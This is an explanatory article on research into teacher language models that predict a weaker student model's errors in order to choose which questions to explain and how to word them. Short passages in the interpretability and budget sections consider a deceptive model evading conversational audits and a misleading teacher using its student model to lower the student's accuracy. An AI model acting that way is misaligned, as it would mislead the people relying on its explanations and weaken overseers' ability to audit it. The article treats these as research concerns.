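# Teacher language models that predict a weaker student's errors before they explain

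## What it means for a teacher to model its student

Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to continue a passage. A more capable model can help a less capable one by writing an explanation for it to read before it answers a question. Researchers call the more capable model the *teacher* and the less capable one the *student*, though a person can take either role. Since 2023 they have also studied teachers that predict what the student will get wrong and use the prediction to choose when to step in and what to write.

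*Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) gives an example in which a LLaMA language model with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) teaches a version with 7 billion. The question is whether the drug Narcan would have prevented Amy Winehouse's death, and the right answer is no. Under one prompt, the teacher wrote that Winehouse was a British singer who died of alcohol poisoning in 2011 and that Narcan is a brand name for naloxone, which treats opioid overdoses, and the student answered yes. Under another prompt, the teacher wrote that Narcan reverses opioid overdoses and that Winehouse died of alcohol poisoning, and the student answered no.

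Both explanations contain the two facts needed to answer the question, but the student combined them correctly only when given the shorter one. A single example is weak evidence, and Saha and colleagues chose this one because it shows that difference. It does, however, illustrate most of the terms used in the subject.

Without help, the student writes out its own reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. Researchers get it to do this by showing it a few worked examples. The reasoning can be quite bad. One question in the same experiment asks whether Albany, Georgia, will reach 100,000 inhabitants before Albany, New York. The student gave the Georgian city about 59,000 people, compared this with a figure of 365,040 for "New York", and concluded no. The conclusion is reasonable, but the second figure matches neither Albany, New York, nor the state.

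An *intervention* replaces the student's own chain of thought with the teacher's explanation, and the student then supplies only the final answer. On questions like these, the explanation gives relevant facts but not the answer. The *gold answer* is the one the dataset records as correct, and the student's accuracy is the share of its answers that match the gold answers. The *intervention budget* is the share of problems on which the teacher may intervene, so with 500 questions and a budget of 20%, it may explain 100.

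### What the teacher has to decide

The teacher has to decide whether to help, which problems to use its budget on, and how to word its explanations. These three decisions are easy to mistake for one because a good human tutor makes them all at once.

Whether a teacher should help depends on what the student would do alone. If the student would answer correctly anyway, an explanation can't improve the answer, and a mistaken or confusing one may make it wrong. So the teacher needs to predict the student's answer both with and without the explanation, which it can't do just by knowing how to solve the problem.

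A teacher that can give only a limited number of explanations has to compare how much each one would help. Suppose the student has a 90% chance of answering question A correctly by itself and 95% after an explanation. On question B its chances are 20% and 25%, and on question C they are 40% and 85%. A teacher with one explanation to give should explain C, which raises the student's chances by 45 percentage points. A teacher that predicted only errors would pick B, where the student is weakest but an explanation adds only 5 points.

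The teacher also has to predict how the student will respond to its wording. In the Winehouse case, two true explanations of the same facts led the student to opposite answers. A *personalized explanation* is one the teacher writes using evidence about what helps that particular student.

The teacher's *mental model of the student* is whatever it uses to make these forecasts. It may be as simple as a prompt containing a few of the student's past answers, or it may be a probability distribution over possible misconceptions or a policy learned in training. The term does not imply that the teacher or the student has an inner life. Saha and colleagues use a stronger term, "theory of mind", which psychologists apply to the ability to attribute mental states to others.

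Distillation, the more familiar way to pass ability from a large model to a small one, does not require the teacher to model its student. The large model writes step-by-step solutions to many problems, a filter often removes those that end in a wrong answer, and researchers train the small model to reproduce the rest. The filter checks only the teacher's work, so a student that already handles fractions well receives the same fraction problems as one that does not. This is a reasonable way to build a good small model when training takes little compute. Saha and colleagues object that it does not test whether the teacher can identify when a student lacks understanding. It also cannot be used to teach a person, because it works by adjusting the student's parameters.

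An intervention, however, changes only the student's input on one problem, whereas distillation trains the student itself. The student may therefore get that problem right and be no better at the next. Improvement on problems that the teacher has not explained is called *transfer*, and researchers have to measure it separately.

### Children choosing toys, agents playing Pac-Man

The idea that a teacher should choose what to teach by how much the learner would gain is older than language models. In cognitive science, its best-known evidence comes from children. Bridgers, Jara-Ettinger and Gweon (2020) studied children aged five to seven in *Young children consider the expected utility of others' learning to decide what to teach*. When the study first appeared online, Gweon told Stanford News (2019) that "people have to be choosy about what they teach" because nobody can teach everything.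 An earlier conference paper on the same work, *Children consider others’ expected costs and rewards when deciding what to teach*, describes the design. Each child chose one of two toys to teach someone. The experimenters varied how rewarding each toy was and how hard it would be for the learner to discover its functions alone.

The children's choices fitted a computational model that maximizes the learner's utility, meaning the reward the learner can expect minus the cost of getting it. Under this model, a delightful toy that works at the press of one obvious button needs no lesson, because the learner will find the button. Stanford News likewise reports that the children favored teaching things that were both rewarding and hard for the learner to pick up unaided. To choose this way, a child has to consider the toy from the learner's position rather than their own. The study supports the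 claim that people reason like this from an early age, but it addresses what to teach and not how to explain it.

Computer scientists reached a similar idea through reinforcement learning, in which a program (an "agent") learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had an agent that had already mastered a game advise a beginner. The teacher saw every situation the student met and every action it took, and could tell the student what to do a fixed number of times. It had no access to the student's internal workings, partly because Torrey and Taylor wanted methods that might one day suit human students, whose patience and attention are limited.

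They compared four rules for spending the advice:

- *Early advising* spends all of it at the start, when the student knows least.
- *Importance advising* saves it for situations where the choice of action matters. The teacher has an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. The importance of s is the gap between its best and worst actions, I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), and the teacher advises only when I(s) reaches a threshold t.
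- *Mistake correcting* adds a condition. The student announces its intended action, and the teacher speaks up only if that action differs from its own choice.
- *Predictive advising* drops the announcement and replaces it with a forecast. After each game the teacher trains a classifier on the student's recent actions. In the next game it advises only when the situation is important and the classifier predicts a mistake.

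Mistake correcting is the ceiling for predictive advising, because a teacher with perfect forecasts would give the same advice without having to ask the student. How close predictive advising comes to that ceiling depends a good deal on the forecasts. In Pac-Man, with 1,000 pieces of advice (about half the moves in one well-played game), the classifier was right 79% of the time for one type of student, and predictive advising matched the ceiling. For another type it was right 86% of the time, and predictive advising beat importance advising but fell short of mistake correcting. When a teacher tried to predict a student that represented the game differently, accuracy fell to 61% in one pairing, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising. When its forecasts are wrong, a teacher wastes advice on moves the student had right and withholds it on moves the student had wrong.

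Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, was even harder for the classifier. It picked the right one of three actions 44% to 59% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Predictive advising lost its advantage in this task, and in one pairing it did no better than no advice.

Perhaps the most interesting result concerns a teacher that was worse than its student could become. One set of Pac-Man agents could learn to average about 2,600 points a game and another set about 3,800. When a teacher from the lower group advised a student from the higher one, early advising and importance advising made no measurable difference. The two rules that aimed at mistakes did help, and the students went on to outperform their teacher. So the student's errors can be worth predicting even when the teacher is the less able of the two. (One caution about all these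 comparisons: Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best, which flatters every rule that has a threshold over early advising, which has none.)

Researchers later studied what makes a good adviser, and whether a teacher could learn when to advise instead of following a fixed rule. In *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017) also used Pac-Man and a limited advice budget. They found that both a teacher's average performance and its variability relative to that average matter.

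Moving from Pac-Man to language makes the teacher's job harder in one way and easier in another. In the game, advice is an action that the student carries out, so the teacher doesn't need to predict how the student will respond to it. An explanation can reach the student intact and still fail, as the first Winehouse text did, so a teacher that works in words must predict the student's answer both before and after the help. The job is easier because a language model that answers test questions without further training doesn't change, unlike a human student. The Pac-Man students were constantly learning, which made old observations of them a poor guide to their next move.

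### The weak student as a stand-in for a person

This also matters for AI safety because, if AI systems come to know things that people do not, people will have to judge the systems' work partly from the systems' explanations. A person reviewing a long program written by a model more skilled than any reviewer is in the student's position. Researchers can reproduce that gap with a stronger and a weaker language model, using questions with known answers to check whether the explanation left the weaker model better informed. They can repeat the test thousands of times and give the same student the same question with and without help, which is impossible with a person who remembers the first attempt.

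A student model is a rough stand-in for a human student. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, the student model treats the teacher's text as its own reasoning and goes straight to an answer, whereas a person can doubt an explanation, ask about it or stop reading. Torrey and Taylor were interested in human students but tested only software agents. Such experiments can show that a teaching method works on some reader, but measuring the size of its effect on people requires testing it on people.

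In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that AI models should help people understand them. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain why AI models behave as they do. Most of its methods are what Kim and colleagues call "inspective", meaning that researchers open the model and examine its parts. In *agentic interpretability*, the model takes the initiative over a conversation of many turns, "developing and leveraging a mental model of the user" to help that person form a better mental model of it.

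To show why a machine needs a model of its user, Kim and colleagues imagine one that tries to explain things but has no information about its listener. It might do well on simple matters by guessing or by covering everything at length. On hard ones, it would be like an assistant that has to be reminded at every turn that the user has never studied string theory. They also draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone but can do with guidance. Question C in the example above is such a task, and a teacher has to know the student to find it. In one of their examples, a chess program finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then builds puzzles to address that weakness.

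These illustrations are hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal will be hard to test. The person's replies are part of the method, so two runs with different people are hardly the same experiment. The researchers suggest using language models in place of people during development, for a fast and cheap signal, but they still want the final measure to come from people. One such measure tests transfer with a human student by asking the person to predict the model's behavior on new examples after the conversation.

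They warn that the proposal depends on a cooperative model. A conversation trades completeness for interactivity, and it may miss important behaviors of a model that is trying to deceive. For high-stakes safety work, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they think inspective methods may fit better. They add that a model's picture of its user may change its behavior in subtle and unwanted ways. This worry seems, if anything, understated, because a misleading teacher, which uses its predictions to lower the student's accuracy, would benefit from an accurate picture of the student as much as an honest teacher does.

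Kim and colleagues offer a partial answer. Researchers could question a model while switching off or amplifying parts of its internal machinery, then compare its account with the changes they made. A deceptive model would have to keep its account consistent with evidence it does not control. Kim and colleagues also argue that, as of mid-2025, most advanced models did not yet consistently show severe and overt deception, and that researchers should develop these methods while models remain largely cooperative.

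## Choosing which questions to explain

The NeurIPS 2023 version of *Can Language Models Teach?*, by Saha, Hase and Bansal, studies which questions a teacher model should explain when it can give only a fixed number of explanations. The paper introduced this problem for language models, and its strongest evidence is on this problem.

The models are long superseded. The student, LLaMA-7B, solved fewer than 10% of the arithmetic word problems in the GSM8k dataset. In *Pay for Hints, Not Answers*, Dong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) got at least 73% on GSM8k from an unaided Llama model less than half that size. The accuracy figures below therefore don't show what current models can do, but the differences between them are still informative because only the choice of questions the teacher explains was changed.

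### Models, questions and budgets

The students and teachers came from two families of open models, Google's Flan-T5 and Meta's LLaMA. Saha and colleagues used Flan-T5-Large, which has 780 million parameters, the bigger Flan-T5-XL, and LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 65 billion parameters. The larger model of a family usually taught the smaller one, but they also swapped the roles, paired models across families and tried explanations written by people.

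They tested the students on three datasets:

- StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that depend on facts the question doesn't mention. One asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar. Guessing gets about half of them right.
- CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, with five options each.
- GSM8k has word problems that take several steps of arithmetic.

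On StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA, an explanation gives only relevant facts, as in the Winehouse case. On GSM8k, the explanation is the calculation itself, which ends in the answer, so the teacher sent only the first step to avoid giving the answer away. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The teacher sends 48/2 = 24, which is half the work in a problem this short, and the student still has to work out that it must add 48.

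Budgets ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Each explanation the teacher sent counted equally against the budget, whatever its length, and unsent drafts did not count. This matters because the method below needs a draft explanation for every question, including those on which the student gets no help. A system that pays for every word its large model writes would save much less.

Saha and colleagues ran each comparison at least three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. On StrategyQA, the standard deviation across runs was mostly between 1 and 3 points, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence of a real effect.

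### Explaining questions at random

The simplest teacher picks questions at random. With a budget of 100%, the student reads an explanation for every question, so there is nothing to pick. This table gives the student's accuracy, in percent, at that budget and without any explanations.

| Student | Teacher | Dataset | Alone | Model explains all | People explain all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | StrategyQA | 58.5 | 63.0 | 82.0 |
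| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-65B | StrategyQA | 61.1 | 69.4 | 81.2 |
| Flan-T5-Large | Flan-T5-XL | CommonsenseQA | 84.8 | 89.7 | 95.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | GSM8k (first step only) | 9.6 | 12.3 | 21.1 |

A stronger model's explanations help in every row, and the student's accuracy mostly rises as the budget increases from 0% to 100%. The teacher doesn't have to come from the student's model family. Flan-T5-Large reached 67.0% on StrategyQA with LLaMA-65B as its teacher, a larger gain than it got from Flan-T5-XL.

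Human explanations did far better than any model's, perhaps partly because their writers were justifying the answer marked correct in the dataset, while the teacher models had to work the answer out. But Saha and colleagues point out that these writers had no particular student in mind, so their explanations may not be the best a human teacher could do.

Explanations from weaker teachers lowered the student's accuracy. On StrategyQA, Flan-T5-XL scored 68.1% on its own and 61.9% when given Flan-T5-Large's explanations for every question. LLaMA-65B fell from 77.6% to 69.1% with LLaMA-7B as its teacher. Weaker teachers also lowered accuracy on the other two datasets.

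A large model reading a small model's explanations scores almost the same as the small model reading the large model's (61.9% and 63.0% in the Flan-T5 pair, 69.1% and 69.4% in the LLaMA pair). In both families, that is roughly halfway between the scores of the two models working alone. Half of the larger model's advantage seems to come from the facts it writes down, which are all an explanation can pass on, and half from how it uses them.

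### Predicting the gain from an explanation

An explanation is worth sending if it makes the student more confident in the gold answer. Confidence has a plain numerical meaning here. It is the probability that the student assigns to an answer, which anyone running the model can read off from its output. Write c_pre for the student's confidence in the gold answer when it reasons alone, and c_post for its confidence after it reads the teacher's explanation. The true utility of the intervention is the difference:

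U = c_post − c_pre

The teacher can't measure c_post without sending the explanation, and the budget limits how many explanations it can send. So Saha and colleagues have the teacher predict both quantities by imitating the student, using a five-step procedure.

1. The teacher observes the student on a handful of questions. For each one it records the question, the gold answer, the student's own explanation, the teacher's explanation, and the answer that the student gave with each explanation.
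2. To predict what the student would do alone, the teacher reads a prompt that tells it to simulate an AI model's answer. The prompt lists the student's own explanations and answers as examples. Given a new question, the teacher then writes an explanation and an answer as if it were the student. The probability it puts on the gold answer is the prediction ĉ_pre.
3. To predict what the student would do with help, the teacher reads a similar prompt in which the examples pair its own explanations with the answers the student gave after reading them. It inserts its explanation of the new question and predicts only the final answer. The probability on the gold answer is now ĉ_post.
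4. The expected utility is Û = ĉ_post − ĉ_pre.
5. The teacher ranks all the questions by Û and explains them from the top until the budget runs out.

Suppose the gold answer is "no". If the teacher predicts that the student will give "no" a probability of 0.3 alone and 0.8 with an explanation, the expected utility is 0.5 and the question ranks near the top. If it predicts 0.7 alone and 0.4 with an explanation, the expected utility is −0.3 and the question ranks near the bottom, because the explanation would probably make the student's answer worse.

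That second case is plausible. In one of the examples in the prompts, the question about the two Albanys, the teacher's explanation gave the one in New York a population of 328,058, more than three times the real figure. The student still answered correctly, but errors like this are a good reason for the teacher to check its explanations before sending them.

The teacher's mental model of the student is a pair of prompts with a few examples in them. The method involves no training, and the teacher has no access to the student's internals. At this stage, the predictions affect only which explanations the teacher sends, not how it words them.

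### What 200 explanations are worth

Saha and colleagues report percentages, which hide how much each explanation achieves. Scaled to 1,000 StrategyQA questions, with Flan-T5-XL teaching Flan-T5-Large, the number of correct answers comes out like this:

| Questions explained | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 585 | 604 | 611 | 610 | 643 | 630 |
| Expected utility | 585 | 678 | 713 | 712 | 699 | 630 |
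| True utility | 585 | 766 | 808 | 815 | 786 | 630 |

With a 20% budget, the teacher can explain 200 questions. If it chooses them at random, the student gets about 19 more answers right, or one for every ten explanations. Choosing by expected utility adds about 93, nearly one for every two. Choosing by true utility, which amounts to a perfect forecast, adds about 180. That is close to the limit, since 200 explanations can correct at most 200 answers. Expected utility, which takes only a pair of prompts, therefore improves on random choice by a little under half as much as a perfect forecast does.

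The 200 chosen explanations also led to more correct answers than all 1,000 together (678 versus 630). The same happened on GSM8k, where LLaMA-7B scored 13.7% when LLaMA-13B chose the 20% of problems to help with and 12.3% when LLaMA-7B received the first step of every problem, although that difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

Explaining every question can help the student less than explaining only some, because some explanations turn right answers into wrong ones. In the true-utility row, correct answers rise from 585 to 815 over the first 600 explanations, then fall to 630 over the last 400. The teacher's explanations therefore correct at least 230 wrong answers and spoil at least 185 right ones, so explaining every question produces a net gain of 45.

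Expected utility imperfectly separates the questions where an explanation helps from those where it hurts. The first 200 explanations add 93 correct answers and the next 200 add 35. The third batch of 200 adds nothing, the fourth loses about 13, and the last loses 69. Accuracy therefore peaks at about 71%, with 40% to 60% of the questions explained, and drops to 63% when the teacher explains them all. The size of that last loss suggests that the forecasts carry real information, because the teacher's help did the most harm on the questions it ranked lowest. A misleading teacher could explain those questions first. The loss also suggests that the teacher would do better to stop when the expected utility turns negative, even if there is budget left.

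The random row jumps to 64.3% at 800 explanations and then falls, but this is probably noise. Another set of random draws with the same pair of models and the same budget gave 62.4%.

### Why simpler rankings do worse

Saha and colleagues tested ranking questions by the teacher's confidence in its own answers and explaining the highest-confidence questions first. With a 20% budget, the student scored 58.7%, practically the same as with no help, and the ranking did worse than random choice at every budget that left a choice of questions. The teacher's confidence depends on the question and the teacher, so it doesn't indicate whether this student needs help, and questions that are easy for the teacher are often easy for the student too.

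Using only one of the two predictions in the expected-utility calculation works better, but not as well as using both. At the 20% budget, the student reached 64.2% when the teacher explained the questions on which it predicted the student would do worst alone (the lowest ĉ_pre), and 64.8% when it explained those on which it predicted the student would do best with help (the highest ĉ_post). The student reached 67.8% when the teacher explained the questions with the largest predicted gain from help (the highest ĉ_post − ĉ_pre).

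The first of these rankings would be weak even with a perfect forecast of the student's errors. Saha and colleagues also ranked the questions by the student's real confidence in the gold answer, lowest first. The first 200 explanations then added about 98 correct answers and the next 200 added about 119, so the questions with the lowest confidence were harder to fix than the ones just above them. A student that assigns almost no probability to the right answer may need more than a couple of facts to change its answer.

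Dong and colleagues found something similar when they compared students of different strengths. Their teacher was a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that solved 98.0% of a GSM8k test set, and its hints were the opening portion of its own solution. With 90% of the solution in front of it, a student with 1 billion parameters rose from 42.8% to 76.0%, which closes about 60% of its gap to the teacher. A student with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.8% to 95.2% and closed about 79%. The weakest student had the most to gain and used the smallest share of it. (A hint that long hardly leaves anything to solve, which makes the failures of the 1-billion-parameter student all the more striking.)

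### What happens without the answer key

The gains so far have an important qualification. The teacher had the gold answers.

Step 3 required the gold answers because ĉ_post is the predicted probability of the gold answer after the teacher's explanation. If the teacher gets its facts wrong and its explanation points to "yes" when the gold answer is "no", the simulated student will probably answer "yes". ĉ_post will then be low, and the question will drop down the list. The gold answers therefore let the teacher discard its own bad explanations. This helps Flan-T5-XL a lot, because it gets almost a third of the StrategyQA questions wrong by itself, but the benefit has little to do with understanding the student.

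When the teacher lacks the gold answers, Saha and colleagues have it treat its own answers as correct. The check then no longer screens out bad explanations, because a mistaken explanation and a mistaken answer usually come from the same misunderstanding. The two are consistent, so ĉ_post is high and the bad explanation can rank at the top of the list.

Expected utility helped the student less when the teacher lacked the answer key. At the 20% budget, Flan-T5-Large scored 62.3% with expected utility and 60.4% with random choice, compared with 67.8% for expected utility when the teacher had the key. The 71% peak also disappeared, as the student scored no higher than about 63% with expected utility at any budget. At the 80% budget, expected utility did slightly worse than random choice, 63.0% to 64.3%.

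The full calculation also lost its lead over simpler rules. Predicting only how the student would do alone gave 62.6% at the 20% budget, slightly above expected utility. Explaining the questions on which the student reported the least confidence in any answer gave 61.1% at the 20% budget but 65.1% at the 60% budget, where expected utility gave 62.4%. The order of these methods probably means little, because it changes from budget to budget and the variation between runs is large. But with this pair of models, there is no good evidence that simulating the student's response to help was worthwhile without the gold answers.

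Gold answers matter less when the teacher is stronger. LLaMA-65B answers 77.6% of the StrategyQA questions correctly by itself, so its own answers are a better substitute for the gold ones. At the 20% budget, its student LLaMA-7B scored 62.3% with random choice, 66.2% with expected utility based on the teacher's answers, and 66.5% with expected utility based on gold answers. Using the teacher's answers therefore kept almost all of the advantage over random choice. It kept less at larger budgets. At 40%, the three scores were 64.9%, 67.4% and 70.2%, so about half of the advantage remained.

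Two of the gains that Saha and colleagues highlight are easy to misread because they use different baselines. The "7 points" is Flan-T5-Large's gain over random choice at the 20% budget (67.8% against 60.4%), with gold answers. Its gain over no help is 9.3 points. The "5 points" is LLaMA-7B's gain over no help (66.2% against 61.1%), without gold answers, and its gain over random choice is 3.9 points.

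The choice of baseline also affects what the statistics support. Saha and colleagues give a p-value of 0.02 for the 5-point gain, which is decent evidence that LLaMA-7B does better with these explanations than without them. But that test doesn't compare choosing the questions well with choosing them at random, which is the comparison that matters here.

Whether it is reasonable to assume an answer key depends on the use. A tutor working through a set of exercises normally has one, but a model has none when explaining a question that nobody has answered before to a person who can't check the explanation.

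### A weaker teacher with a stronger student

Explanations from the teacher, Flan-T5-Large, lowered the accuracy of the student, Flan-T5-XL, when questions were chosen at random, but raised it when the teacher chose them by expected utility. The student scored 68.1% alone, 70.9% when the teacher explained 20% of the questions, and 72.6% when it explained 60%. Beyond that, the added explanations did more harm than good, and accuracy fell to 61.9% when the teacher explained every question, the same as with random choice.

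According to Saha and colleagues, a weaker teacher can help a stronger student because their strengths are complementary. The weaker model can have the right facts on some questions where the stronger one doesn't, and those are the questions it should explain. The student would have reached 79.9% if the teacher had picked the best 20% of the questions, ranked by true utility. Similarly, Torrey and Taylor's weaker Pac-Man teachers helped only when they aimed their advice at mistakes.

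The teacher had the gold answers here too, and they seem to account for most of the benefit. When the teacher ranked the questions only by how badly it expected the student to do alone, the student never got above 67.0%, which is below its unaided score. When it ranked them only by the student's predicted confidence in the gold answer after help, the student reached 70.6% at the 20% budget and 72.5% at the 60% budget, nearly matching the full calculation. So the useful information was which of the teacher's explanations led to the right answer, and predicting how the student would do alone added almost nothing.

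Without the answer key, Flan-T5-Large would have to judge its explanations by its own answers, which are right 58.5% of the time, while the student it is meant to help is right 68.1% of the time. That seems unlikely to work unless there were some other way to tell which of the teacher's answers were right. The result is best understood as showing that some of a weak model's explanations can help a stronger one, if somebody can pick them out.

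### Closing the gap to true utility

At the 20% budget, Flan-T5-Large scored almost 9 points lower with expected utility than with true utility, even when expected utility used the answer key. Saha and colleagues conclude that a better mental model of the student could improve performance further. Later work gives some indication of how hard such a model is to build.

Being good at a subject does not make a model good at predicting someone else's mistakes in it. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025), a study of mathematical misconceptions, every model was much worse at simulating students' incorrect answers than at solving the problems. One model's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 66.3%, and another's from 74.1% to 40.6%. The simulation task is harder than the one Saha and colleagues set, because a mathematics problem can have many wrong answers and a yes-or-no question has only one. Still, the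 results show why a teacher model that answers questions well may choose the wrong ones to explain.

Predicting only whether a student will be right or wrong is easier, and another model seems to do it as well as the student itself. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained two large models to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama3-70B would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. Llama3-70B's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B's predictions about Llama3-70B were right 78.2% of the time. Llama3-70B gets about 78% of MMLU right, so a predictor that always answered "correct" would have done as well, and these results don't show that either model is a good predictor.

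A record of the student's past answers helps more. In one test, Xiao and colleagues asked a model with 32 billion parameters to judge whether answers by a student model, Llama3.1-8B, were right. Adding five similar questions to the prompt, along with the student's earlier answers and whether each was correct, raised the judge's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.1%. These additions resemble the examples in the 2023 prompts, although the predictor here also saw the answer it was judging. The method helped only larger predictors, which may partly explain why Flan-T5-XL struggled.

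The teacher can also wait and watch the student try. Dong and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They first gave a 3-billion-parameter student hints of different lengths on thousands of problems and recorded the shortest hint that led to a correct answer. From these records they trained a small predictor to decide whether a new problem needs a hint and how long it should be. (If the predicted hint is very long, the system hands the whole problem to the large model.)

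In *proactive* mode, the predictor sees only the problem. In *reactive* mode, the student first attempts the problem two or three times, and the predictor is used only if those attempts don't agree enough. On GSM8k, the student scored 73.0% alone and 80.9% in proactive mode. Reactive mode reached 89.1% at the same cost, a gain of about 8 points from the student's attempts. Even after training on thousands of measured responses, this was well below the 98.0% that perfect decisions would have reached for slightly less money. Dong and colleagues count the cost of every word the large model produces, which the 2023 experiment did not do.

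The student could also choose which questions to have explained. In *Learning to Ask* (Kim, Li and Lee, 2026), small models could consult a stronger adviser once per problem. Without training, they did not reliably ask more often on harder problems, and often asked less. When they did ask, the advice often lowered their accuracy compared with matched attempts without it. The adviser received only the model's question, which in many cases left out information it needed.

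Kim, Li and Lee used training to improve a student's decisions about when to ask for help. The student, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, attempted each training problem 16 times alone. If it succeeded 12 times or fewer, they rewarded it for asking for help on that problem, and otherwise they rewarded it for not asking. This reward depends only on how the student does alone, an approach that fell short in 2023. They used it because the gain from asking depends on how well the student words its question, which it had not yet learned to do. They then trained a separate model to write the questions, and after that trained the student to use the replies. The complete system got more accuracy for its cost than earlier ways of combining a small and a large model. In some settings it matched or beat a perfect rule for deciding which whole problems to hand over to the large model.

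## Tailoring explanations and testing on unexplained questions

The teacher has to choose the right questions to explain and write explanations the student can use. Saha and colleagues therefore gave the teacher a second mental model of the student, which shapes its explanations. They also tested whether reading explanations of a few questions helps the student answer others.

### A prompt made of explanations that worked

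StrategyQA comes with explanations written by people. Saha and colleagues chose a few questions that the student got wrong with its own explanation but right with the human one, and put them in the teacher's prompt. Each example contains the question, the gold answer, the human explanation that helped and the student's explanation that didn't. The teacher then uses these examples to guide its explanations of new questions.

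The control prompt contains human explanations picked at random, whether or not they helped this student. In the main version of the control, the teacher reasons before answering. In a second version, it answers first and then justifies the answer. Every teacher still chooses its questions by expected utility and has the gold answers for that step.

This table gives the student's accuracy on StrategyQA, in percent, at each budget.

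| Student and teacher | Explanations | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-Large, Flan-T5-XL | Control, answer first | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.2 | 68.0 | 60.4 |
| Flan-T5-Large, Flan-T5-XL | Control, reasoning first | 67.8 | 71.3 | 71.2 | 69.9 | 63.0 |
| Flan-T5-Large, Flan-T5-XL | Personalized | 69.3 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 62.7 |
| Flan-T5-Large, Flan-T5-XL | Written by people | 72.3 | 77.7 | 81.5 | 82.1 | 81.4 |
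| LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-65B | Control, reasoning first | 66.5 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-65B | Personalized | 69.0 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 | 69.6 |

At the 20% budget, personalization added 1.5 points for Flan-T5-Large, with standard deviations across runs of 1.5 points for the control and 1.3 for the personalized explanations. It added 2.4 points for LLaMA-7B, where both standard deviations were 1.3 points. Each average may rest on as few as three runs, so neither gain is secure. Elsewhere, Saha and colleagues give the LLaMA control's standard deviation as 3.3 points for the same average. One of the two figures is presumably a misprint, and the larger one would make the LLaMA gain even less certain. At the 80% budget, the personalized explanations did 1.3 points worse than the control for Flan-T5-Large.

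At the 100% budget, where only the explanations differ, personalized explanations were no better than ordinary ones when averaged over all the questions. The two kinds led to scores of 62.7% and 63.0% for one student and 69.6% and 69.4% for the other.

The gains at small budgets could still be real. Scaled to 1,000 questions, the personalized explanations put Flan-T5-Large about 15 correct answers ahead after 600 explanations, but it lost that lead over the last 400. LLaMA-7B was about 24 ahead after 200 explanations and about one ahead at the end. Differences this small could also be noise, but perhaps a tailored explanation influences the student more, helping when the teacher has the facts right and hurting when it doesn't. Tailoring would then help only when the teacher also chooses well which questions to explain.

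At the 20% budget, having the teacher reason before it answers raised Flan-T5-Large's score by 1.3 points, nearly as much as personalization did, without using any information about the student. Human explanations, which were not tailored to Flan-T5-Large, beat the personalized ones by 3 points at the 20% budget and by almost 19 at 100%. The teacher's knowledge of the subject seems to matter a good deal more here than how well it tailors its explanations to the student.

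### What the personalized explanations look like

The two Winehouse explanations came from this experiment, the longer one from the control prompt and the shorter, successful one from the personalization prompt.

Another pair of explanations addresses whether the US president during the Spanish-American War died in a similar way to Abraham Lincoln. Under the control prompt, the teacher, LLaMA-65B, wrote five sentences that dated the war, named William McKinley as president at the time, said an assassin killed him in 1901, and gave the war fought during Lincoln's presidency and the year Lincoln was assassinated. The student answered no, although the explanation contained everything it needed. Under the personalization prompt, the teacher wrote only that McKinley was assassinated in 1901 and was the 25th president, and the student correctly answered yes.

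Saha and colleagues describe the personalized explanations as shorter, simpler and more focused on the question, and suggest that the longer ones may distract a weak student. In the McKinley case, the short version leaves out how Lincoln died and which war McKinley presided over, so the student had to supply both facts or guess, with a 50% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question.

Some pairs differ in more than length. One question asks whether the actress Brooke Shields could succeed at the University of Pennsylvania. The control explanation gives her profession and calls the university a private Ivy League institution, while the personalized one says she attended Princeton, a better fact that would probably help most readers. An explanation can also be good for the student's score without being accurate. Another question asks whether Planned Parenthood, which provides reproductive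 health care, can tell your university that you have herpes. The student answered correctly with the personalized explanation, which says the organization has no access to your medical records, but that can hardly be true of the organization's own patients.

Saha and colleagues print five pairs of explanations, all chosen because only the personalized one worked. With LLaMA-7B, personalized and ordinary explanations scored within 0.2 points of each other when the teacher explained every question, so there must be nearly as many questions on which only the ordinary explanation worked. A sample of those would also have been useful.

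### Better style or a better fit?

A short, relevant explanation might help any weak student. The personalization prompt selects explanations that worked on this student, so it also selects clear explanations and questions for which a couple of facts are enough. A teacher could learn these general patterns without learning anything particular to the student.

Researchers could test whether the teacher tailors its explanations to a particular student by using the helpful examples from Flan-T5-Large to prompt a teacher for LLaMA-7B, and vice versa. If each student does best with the examples gathered from it, the teacher has learned something about that student, but if the source of the examples makes no difference, the teacher has learned a good general style. Saha and colleagues don't report such a test, nor one in which the teacher is simply told to be brief.

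They later toned down their description of the method. The June 2023 version has "via Theory of Mind" in its title, while the November 2023 revision has "via Personalization". The earlier abstract calls the method "a Theory of Mind approach", but the NeurIPS abstract says only that effective teachers' theory of mind inspired it. The newer wording is easier to defend, though without the swap even "personalization" is an interpretation.

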